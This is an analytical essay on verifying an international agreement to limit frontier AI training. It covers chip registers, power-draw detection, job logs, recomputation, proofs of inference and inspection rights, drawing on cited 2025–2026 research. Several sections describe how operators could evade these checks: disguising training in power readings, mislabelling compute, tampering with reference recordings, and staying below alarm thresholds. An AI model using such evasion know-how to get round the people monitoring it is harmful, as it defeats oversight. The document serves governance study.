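An undeclared data centre can be easier to detect while it is being built than once it is running. Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed, where the water would cool them. In open water, the heat would probably not show at the surface, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site. But only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Inspectors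 could track these ships and watch the shipyards that make pressure-resistant hulls.

Repairs would also be a problem at such a site. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians could reach them and deliveries would attract little attention.

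A hidden site on land would need chillers, switches and other specialised equipment as well as chips. Foreign suppliers' sales records could reveal these purchases, much as import records exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium. The method would work best against a country that imports the equipment. A country with its own manufacturers could keep the sales out of foreign records, though it would have to trust more people with the secret.

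The number of people a hidden AI project needs could be one of the inspectors' main advantages. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a hidden project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. AI systems that take over engineering work could reduce the number of people needed.

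Workers' decisions to report are not really independent of one another, because a government can select loyal workers and threaten all of them. Iraq's biological programme had a large staff, but UNSCOM uncovered it through accounting. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government cannot easily cut off contact. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards.

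*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that cooling technicians and hardware vendors would know about data centres. It proposes sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips, but concedes that the stings would probably not catch a government.

### Small sites and older stocks

The 20,000 missing chips would draw roughly 20 to 30 MW in a single building, and satellites would have a good chance of finding an undisguised site of that size. If the chips were split evenly among 20 buildings, each building would draw only 1 to 1.5 MW. Rahman concludes that developers could spread a large training run across many small sites, though it would cost more than in one data centre. Inspectors therefore cannot assume that a small site is harmless.

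MIRI's report favours tracking chips over searching for data centres mainly because chips are becoming more energy-efficient. It calculates that 5,000 H100s would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and cites an estimate that computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site using the same amount of power could do about four times as much work after three years. Even if a satellite search still found every site above 10 MW, the smaller sites it missed could therefore hold more compute.

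Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but nobody has kept a central record of the millions already in use. Governments would have to declare their opening stocks, and inspectors would check these against old sales records, much as the IAEA did with South Africa's enriched uranium. But a government that planned to cheat, unlike South Africa's, would have a strong reason to leave some chips out of its first declaration, when the records were weakest.

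Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. This is right in principle, but that first search could take years. Old chips would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones, while better training methods would make those still working more useful. It is not clear which effect would be stronger.

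### Chips and controlled weapons materials

MIRI's report recommends that governments treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. Chips share some of the features that make nuclear material controllable. They are physical objects that developers cannot do without, and very few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. Chips also have individual serial numbers, whereas a government can divide a batch of uranium and mix it with another.

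Missing chips are much harder to find than missing nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and processing them leaves traces that inspectors can collect on a swab. A chip gives off nothing distinctive, and from a distance the building it is in may look like any other that houses computers. Nuclear inspectors also deal with a limited number of facilities, but chips are in wide commercial use, so AI inspectors would have to deal with cloud companies, universities and thousands of smaller buyers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

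A threshold for chips would also be less stable than one for uranium. Physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as chips and training methods improve, so negotiators would have to revise any limit every few years.

Chips also keep no lasting physical record of their work. Irradiation changes nuclear fuel, which is why the IAEA wanted to measure North Korea's fuel rods. A chip that has just been used for an illegal training run looks the same as one that has been used all month to answer customers' questions. A government could therefore break the agreement while every chip stayed in its registered place.

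## Checking what a declared data centre computed

Inspectors who have found every chip still have to check what the chips compute. If an agreement limits training but allows inference, they must be able to tell the two apart. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers, while inference uses the model to answer users' requests without changing the weights.

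Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

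Inspectors could settle many questions by reading everything on the machines, but few companies or governments would allow it. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, whereas an inspector who photographed Iraq's enrichment magnets would still have needed to build a plant to enrich uranium. The training data and code also contain commercial secrets, and a government may use the same cluster for military or intelligence work.

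The table lists the main methods in rough order of the access they need.

| Method | What inspectors install or receive | What it can show | What it exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Meters on supply cables | Whether power use looks like training | The timing and scale of the work | Good results on GPU recordings; only simulations for whole sites |
| Network measurement | Devices that copy some of the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Possibly weights, data and users' requests | A proposal with unsolved technical problems |
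| Workload logs | A record of every job | Little without other checks | Projects, staff and customers | Possible with ordinary software |
| Classification | Logs, with code and data where necessary | Whether a job is of a kind the agreement limits | Research plans | Accurate on undisguised jobs, much less so on disguised ones |
| Recomputation | Code, data and saved weights, on trusted computers | Whether a sampled job gave its reported result | Almost everything, unless the computers are secure | Open research problems |
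| Dedicated verification hardware | Devices in the data centre and a shared site for analysis | Whether the work followed agreed rules | Very little, if it works as intended | Several years away |

### Power and network measurements

When a large model is trained, thousands of chips usually calculate in parallel, exchange their results and start again about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Power use during inference is less regular because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. Inspectors could look for the training cycle with a meter on the building's power supply, without learning anything about the weights or data.

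Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows the rhythm in a data centre's power draw as it speeds up and slows down. Given five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods.

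They also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, a developer using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

These detection rates come from simulated power readings, since the team had no measurements from a real data centre. The software detects only a regular cycle, so it would also flag any other job with a similar cycle.

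In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor around a supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into one GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip). Software trained only on examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors at a large site would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

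The result depends on a reference recording that contains only the permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded that work, the software could later miss hidden training without raising any suspicious alarms. Inspectors would need to control the recording, much as UNSCOM needed sound baselines at Iraqi factories.

Power meters are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power use as:

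P = rF + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only P. The energy per operation depends on the kind of calculation and on how the operator runs the chip, so the same reading could mean a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

If the other power use is known exactly, the hidden work that a meter cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity, is at most:

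h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden

Inspectors must accept any energy use per declared operation between r_min and r_max as honest. If declared work takes up a share h of capacity and a hidden operation uses at least r_hidden, the operator could hide work equal to h(r_max − r_min)/r_hidden of capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that declared work takes up half the capacity, an honest operation uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one uses at least 0.8. The operator could then hide work equal to 25% of capacity (0.5 × 0.4/0.8).

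Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chip put the worst-case limit on hidden work at 116% of capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic than the declared work. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. The tightest restrictions, which include letting inspectors rerun the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9%.

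Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If newer chips behaved like the A100, the hidden share could be as large as 4.6 × 10^25 operations, more than four times a 10^25 FLOP threshold. Power meters therefore seem more useful for recognising training than for enforcing a precise limit on it.

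Network taps could give inspectors more detail by letting them check whether the traffic between chips matched the declared job. That traffic might include model weights or users' messages, so the analysis would have to run on computers that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing chips, but nobody has yet found a way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared workload.

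A simpler measure would be to restrict the bandwidth between groups of servers. Large training runs need heavy communication between groups, while many inference jobs fit within a single group. But developers can adapt training to slower connections with some loss of efficiency, so a restriction would probably slow a prohibited run rather than prevent it.

### Logs and classification

The data centre's declaration is a log of the jobs it ran. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record every job's GPU-hours, user, chip type and the time it ran. For research jobs, the log would also include code and datasets. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed, whether the output was later used in training, and transcripts unless a customer's contract forbids keeping them.

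Inspectors can check the log's total against the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log contains 66 million hours of work and the operator says the chips were idle for another 5 million, 1 million are missing. At 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the missing hours could provide about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The same gap every month would add up to 10^25 in seven months. Inspectors also need to check the idle hours, and a power meter would help because a working chip draws much more power than an idle one.

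An operator could keep a complete log but describe a training run in it as something else, so inspectors also need to classify the jobs. Rahman and Tajdari, whose results Kimpson and colleagues cite, used measurements from the chips' own monitoring systems to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when they were disguised. The chips' owner also controls the monitoring systems and could falsify the readings, a problem that an external meter avoids.

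Even accurate classification software would give inspectors many false leads. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logged jobs are secretly training, and the software correctly classifies 98% of those jobs and 98% of the innocent ones. It would flag 98 secret training jobs and 198 innocent jobs. Classification would therefore be most useful for choosing which jobs to examine more closely.

A developer might also split a large job into smaller ones that each fall below a threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect this from information that cloud companies could realistically collect. Their optimism depends on assumptions about what those companies can observe, and a state running its own data centres might not let an independent cloud company observe anything.

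Training and inference are also hard to separate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example that operators might prove they are using a cluster for inference and not for training. But modern training often involves running a model many times, scoring its answers and using the best ones to improve it. An operator could produce the answers at one site and update the weights at another. Inspectors at the first site would correctly find only inference, so the agreement would also have to cover what happens to the output.

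### Recomputation

Recomputation means repeating a sample of the declared work to check that it produced the reported result. For a training run, it could work as follows:

1. The operator records the code, data and settings, and saves the weights at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, so that any later change to the record would show.
2. Inspectors pick segments of the run at random. The operator must not know which ones until it has handed over the fingerprints.
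3. A trusted computer loads the weights from the start of a segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
4. If the two do not match, inspectors ask for an explanation and test more segments.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for serial numbers in a chip register. If 1% of the logged segments are false, checking 300 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and they would have to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

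The number of checks inspectors need depends on how much false work they must detect. The cluster of 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its capacity. If that work were divided into equal segments, the operator would have to falsify about 3.2% of them to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. Checking 93 segments would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

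The checks would take little compute. If inspectors divided a run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, into 100,000 segments and repeated 300 of them, they would need 0.3% as much compute as the original run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do this in about six days.

This arithmetic assumes complete logs, because recomputation can confirm that declared work took place but cannot rule out undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine recomputation with power meters or other sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips did. The A100 measurements suggest that this comparison would still leave a margin of several per cent.

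The sample must also be unpredictable. An operator that knew which segments inspectors would choose could make those genuine and falsify the rest. Iraq gained the same advantage when it learned which site an inspection team was heading for.

The most technical assumption is that a computer will give the same result when it repeats the work. Chips round their arithmetic, and small changes in the order of calculations can change the rounding. Inspectors could allow for small differences, but a generous allowance might let false work through. If a check recognised a false segment only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of exposing falsification in 1% of segments, compared with 95% if checks always recognised it. With a strict allowance, 1% of honest segments might fail by accident, which would produce about three false alarms in 300 checks.

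Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make results more reproducible, but list other unsolved problems. Inspectors need tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. They also need a cluster that both sides can secure, because a rerun requires the weights, data and code that the operator most wants to protect.

### Proof without the weights

A cryptographic proof could let inspectors check a computation without receiving a model's weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to a reply, and anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint. This would show, for example, that a company was serving the same model that safety evaluators had tested.

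Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Each proof took up about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took about 72 times the GPU time of normal operation, or 94 times under the heaviest load. If inspectors demanded proofs for a random one in 1,000 replies, total GPU time would rise by about 7%.

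That saving would be possible only if the provider answered every request in a way it could later prove. The prototype uses whole-number arithmetic, while most companies run models with rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the model, none matched that version's top-ranked choice at every point. A provider would have to change how it serves customers or accept a looser check that proves less.

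FlashProve is working software, and anyone can inspect its code. But its performance figures come from its own developers, Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services, and the code is described in its documentation as an unmaintained research project. It also covers only the replies that come with proofs, so the provider could train another model on the next rack without the proofs revealing it.

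### Dedicated verification hardware

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a scheme designed to protect secrets throughout. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had examined and trusted. The hardware would collect evidence about what the chips had done. The shared centre would test that evidence against the agreed rules and release the result without the underlying data.

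As with location-reporting devices, both sides would have to check the equipment for hidden weaknesses. A device that does only one job should be easier to examine than a complete AI chip. Because it would be separate from the chips, governments also might not have to replace the ones they already own.

Some of the technology for checking a data centre's computations already exists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that recent NVIDIA chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it and lets the chip confirm which software it is running. Confidential computing already works on a limited scale for tasks that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive tasks, governments would first have to invest heavily in data centre security.

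Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that governments use AI for secret military work. The five years is their estimate for a programme that nobody has yet carried out, and it begins only when someone funds the work.

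The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sounds more hopeful, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". Inspectors can already estimate how much compute a site has by counting chips, but they can't yet independently confirm how a determined operator divides it between training and other uses.

Research picked up in 2026. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors, confidential computing and mathematical proofs. Amodo, a company, says the field is developing pilot systems, but this is an account of work in progress, not a test result. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the American government to speed up the technology's development so that it is available if governments decide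 they need an agreement.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

A limit on individual training runs leaves out most AI research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the runs that produced finished models took 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Much of the rest goes on experiments that improve later models. Some researchers therefore want to limit the share of compute that a company uses to make AI more capable.

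Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI development, short of turning off the chips, needs audited reports of how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company could follow the rules on the computers that auditors examine and break them on others. The argument seems sound, although Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, already favour a slowdown.

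Dean and Larsen set out the procedure in November 2026. A company would log its jobs, classify them using AI and human reviewers, and express the compute from its different chips in a common unit. It would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a slowdown reduces the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

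The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of the projects that it says do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). If a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. The reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

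Capability research may be hard to recognise even with full access. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, including work that also makes AI safer, but admit that they cannot define the category crisply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that safety research can also advance capabilities, so even an exact account of the compute it used may not mean that capability research has slowed as much as intended.

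Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that their basic procedure, which combines company logs, classification and outside checks, would not withstand a company under strong pressure to evade it. Such a company might use computers outside the audit or mislabel its research. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this figure is an argued estimate, not the result of a trial. They say in introducing the proposal that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

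An error of 6% might be tolerable if the aim is to slow an industry. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay a period of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. If the error is six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. That would exceed the cap by 40% but still be far below the 66% in the illustration.

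The same error would be far too large to enforce a limit on single training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. Six per cent of that is 102,000 H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if each ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second. That is about 30 times the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

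Companies already report some of their compute spending in their financial accounts. Anthropic's filing gives its total compute spending and the cost of serving customers, but Tom's Hardware had to estimate how much of the rest went on free users and how much on research and internal use. The company does not disclose how it decides the split. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to move into financial disclosures or another channel that carries legal liability, so that executives have a reason to check the figures. Liability would give a private company a good reason to report honestly, but it would do little to restrain a government that had ordered the violation.

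### Switching chips off under seal

Governments that wanted to stop training before verification tools were ready could turn the chips off, as David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification technology would later allow the data centres to reopen.

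Inspectors would count the chips, disconnect their power and network cables, and put numbered seals on the racks or doors. Cameras could watch the entrances between visits, and inspectors could return without notice to check the seals and a sample of serial numbers. They would not need to see model weights, data or code.

A large run would also be much easier to detect with a power meter. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 3,200 chips needed for a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days would draw nearly 5 megawatts. An operator might disguise that in a busy data centre, but hardly in one that was supposed to be using almost no power.

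Sealing all the chips would also stop inference. Anthropic alone earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its customers would lose a service that many of them now depend on. Governments could reduce the harm by sealing only some of the chips. That would cap total computing, but operators could still train on the rest, and inspectors would need the other methods to detect it.

Seals also do not cover chips that inspectors never found, and they work only while the host cooperates, as the IAEA learned at North Korea's frozen plutonium plants. A government could probably restart a data centre faster than a reactor. Storing some essential parts elsewhere would slow a restart, though by less if the country could make its own replacements.

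## Access rights and an inspectorate for an AI agreement

Iraq accepted UNSCOM's powers after losing a war. The United States and China would have to grant each other such powers voluntarily, and each would judge every access right by what it would let foreign inspectors learn on its own territory. Nuclear negotiators have faced similar choices. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that they wanted effective monitoring but also to protect state and commercial secrets, limit costs and keep their industries competitive.

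### Which of UNSCOM's rights could transfer

| Right in Iraq | What strong states might accept for AI | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any site | Any registered data centre, plus a yearly quota of other sites | Good for registered sites, poor for military ones |
| Arrive without notice | Immediate entry at registered sites, about a day's notice elsewhere | Good, with managed access inside |
| Copy records and take them abroad | Read logs on site, or receive only the result of a check | Needs managed access |
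| Interview staff | Questions about equipment and jobs, perhaps with an official present | Needs managed access; private interviews unlikely |
| Bring their own equipment | Sensors that both sides have examined | Possible after joint development |
| Remove or destroy items | Seals, and supervised scrapping of old chips | Removal of working chips unlikely |

Inspectors' right to choose which registered data centres they visit should be the easiest to agree on, because the host has already disclosed where the centres are. Access to unregistered sites would be harder to agree on, because these would include military bases and intelligence offices. The United States retreated from very broad chemical weapons inspections once it considered its own secret facilities, and it would probably resist similar access under an AI agreement. A quota would at least limit how many unregistered sites the other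 side could enter.

Short notice matters less for counting chips than for checking files, because an operator could not unbolt thousands of servers in an hour but could delete a log in seconds. The host could therefore have an hour to lock away customers' data without much harm to a chip count, provided it had already given inspectors fingerprints of its logs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft MIRI published in November 2025, allows American and Chinese officials to question AI researchers but lets the researcher's home government oversee the conversation. The same restriction weakened interviews in Iraq, and it would remove much of their value here, because an engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret project in front of an official from the government running it. The draft also offers informants confidential channels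 and asylum, which would probably produce more useful reports than the interviews.

Governments also have to agree on whose inspection equipment to trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that decades of American and Russian arms control talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, although each trusted its own. To get around this, each government could put its own power meter on the same cable. If the readings differed, inspectors would know that at least one meter was wrong.

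UNSCOM could destroy a factory, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreigners remove working chips that its companies use every day. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the Executive Council could order a violator to give up hardware, but only by consensus. The two countries would be the council's first members, so either could veto an order against itself.

### How MIRI's draft would work

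The draft limits both training runs and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored buildings.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
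| Cluster of AI chips | More computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the ban on large training runs. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but a banned run would be very slow. The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that MIRI describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the maximum training compute the ban would allow. The inspectorate could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

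Monitoring would begin with the chips and then extend to what they compute:

1. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government finds its larger clusters, moves them into declared facilities and submits a register of their locations and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, must approve the transfer and may send people to watch.
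3. Before a run in the monitored range, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing.
4. Inspectors check continuously what the chips are doing. If they cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

The third step goes well beyond inspection, because a Chinese official could stop an American company's project by withholding a signature, and an American official could do the same in China. The draft gives the officials a standard to apply by restricting approved runs to a list of permitted techniques. But it also lets either official demand changes, and a government in a trade dispute might be tempted to use this power.

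Challenge inspections would cover suspected sites outside the register. A government would present its evidence to the Executive Council, which would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The host would then have 24 hours to admit a team whose members both governments had approved. During those hours, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

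The 24-hour limit improves on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can have five days. The draft also makes possession of an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed. An operator could wipe the disks while inspectors waited outside, but would still have to account for the undeclared hardware.

The consensus rule is a more serious weakness, because the United States and China, the two countries where a secret project would matter most, could each block an inspection of its own territory. *Article X*, a version of the text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, replaces consensus with a majority vote and has the agreement's own officials carry out the inspection. On a council of two, a majority still means both members, so the change would matter only after other countries joined.

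Twenty inspections would also be far too few for a random search. If one hidden cluster were in one of 1,000 plausible buildings, 20 visits would have a 2% chance of reaching it. Intelligence that narrowed the list to 100 buildings would raise the chance to 20%. MIRI's draft therefore relies heavily on the intelligence agencies of the two main powers. It also requires the inspectorate to give both governments everything it learns, which is the opposite of UNMOVIC's one-way rule. Sharing everything would make the two powers more confident in the findings, but other members would be showing their data centres to two foreign intelligence services.

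The register could also serve as a list of targets. MIRI argues that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable, and the draft says self-defence may require pre-emptive action against a project to build superintelligence. MIRI sees this as a deterrent, but it might also lead a general asked for the coordinates of every large data centre to leave some out. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and proposes building up to it in stages.

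### Mutual inspection, a new body or the IAEA

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to compare 99 verification mechanisms and counted 33 treaties, whereas *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, attributes the same mechanisms to 31 agreements. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). They do so under 53% of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspects under 26% and an existing outside body under 21%.

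These figures describe what negotiators chose and don't measure which choice worked better. Each mechanism counts once, whether inspectors used it hundreds of times or, like the challenge inspection, never. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent trials, because each treaty contributes about three on average and the same two superpowers negotiated many of the bilateral ones. The choice of inspector may also depend on the number of members. Two governments can easily inspect each other, but 20 would form 190 pairs.

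Scoring the treaties does not solve this problem. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates agreements out of 100 on features such as depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scores 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores 18.82. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, even though it lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time. The ranking depends on the weights, which Wan and colleagues chose and let readers change. They conclude that political conditions explain the unusual scores better than the danger of the weapons does.

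Researchers using the same database have also made different recommendations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate, partly because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international body for later.

Mutual inspection would be the quickest design to set up. Washington and Beijing would each trust its own inspectors, and neither would have to wait for an international organisation to recruit staff. But it would send the rival's experts into the most sensitive data centres and leave out chips in other countries. Taiwan would be a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI points to a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections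 through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

A new body could cover many countries and employ people who understand AI. In their proposal, Andersson Sundén and colleagues borrow the OPCW's approach to working with industry and the nuclear test-ban organisation's continuous monitoring, which uses a network of 337 facilities. The new body's independence would depend on who funded it and who appointed its head. UNSCOM's espionage scandal showed that being a UN body is not enough to guarantee independence.

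The IAEA has the cameras, the seals and decades of experience, and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But its legal powers and most of its expertise concern nuclear material, and its members would have to agree to extend both. Borrowing its methods would be easier. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the agency's tools. She concludes that independent researchers could build a version of the agency's database of public information now, but rates full hardware inventories as low in feasibility because they need a central body that can compel companies to report. That rating may be too pessimistic for a first step, since national regulators could collect the inventories under domestic law and exchange them later.

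Mutual inspection with a small joint secretariat seems the most realistic design for a first agreement between the United States and China. The secretariat could hold the registers and keep a common record of disputes. A larger inspectorate would become necessary once enough other countries joined.

### Inspections that need no accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start automatically. A monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from companies. An unexplained anomaly would trigger a visit without any government having to accuse another. They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful ally. This is probably only part of the reason such inspections go unused, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested one against any state.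 Automatic visits would also help with the other reasons, because an inspection would no longer amount to a public accusation.

The trigger would need careful calibration, which the proposal leaves for later work. If the network checked 5,000 data centres every week and each honest site had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm at each check, there would be about five false alarms a week, or 260 a year. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then for logs, and visit only if the answers were unsatisfactory, but each stage would give a guilty operator more time.

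Automatic triggers would work much better at known sites than at hidden ones. A data centre outside the network would send it no data, and a government could falsify the electricity records that might reveal the site. Operators might also learn how large an anomaly had to be to trigger a visit, and stay just below that threshold. Governments would therefore still need a way to request visits based on their own intelligence.

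For either kind of inspection, an AI agreement could replace MIRI's consensus rule with the Chemical Weapons Convention's principle that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. A two-member council could then stop an inspection only if both the United States and China voted to. A host could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would be openly breaking the agreement rather than using a legal veto.

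### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that improving one part of verification can make another worse. He considers a fairly modest agreement under which the United States and China may still carry out large training runs, but must declare them in advance and let the other side monitor them. To check the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how the operator has connected them and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the monitored country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks were.

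In Daley's account, the difficulties then reinforce one another:

1. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides.
2. The other side becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

AI could speed up this cycle. The software that detects a prohibited run might also work out a laboratory's research schedule from months of routine reports. A government would have to consider what future systems could infer from stored data as well as what analysts can infer today.

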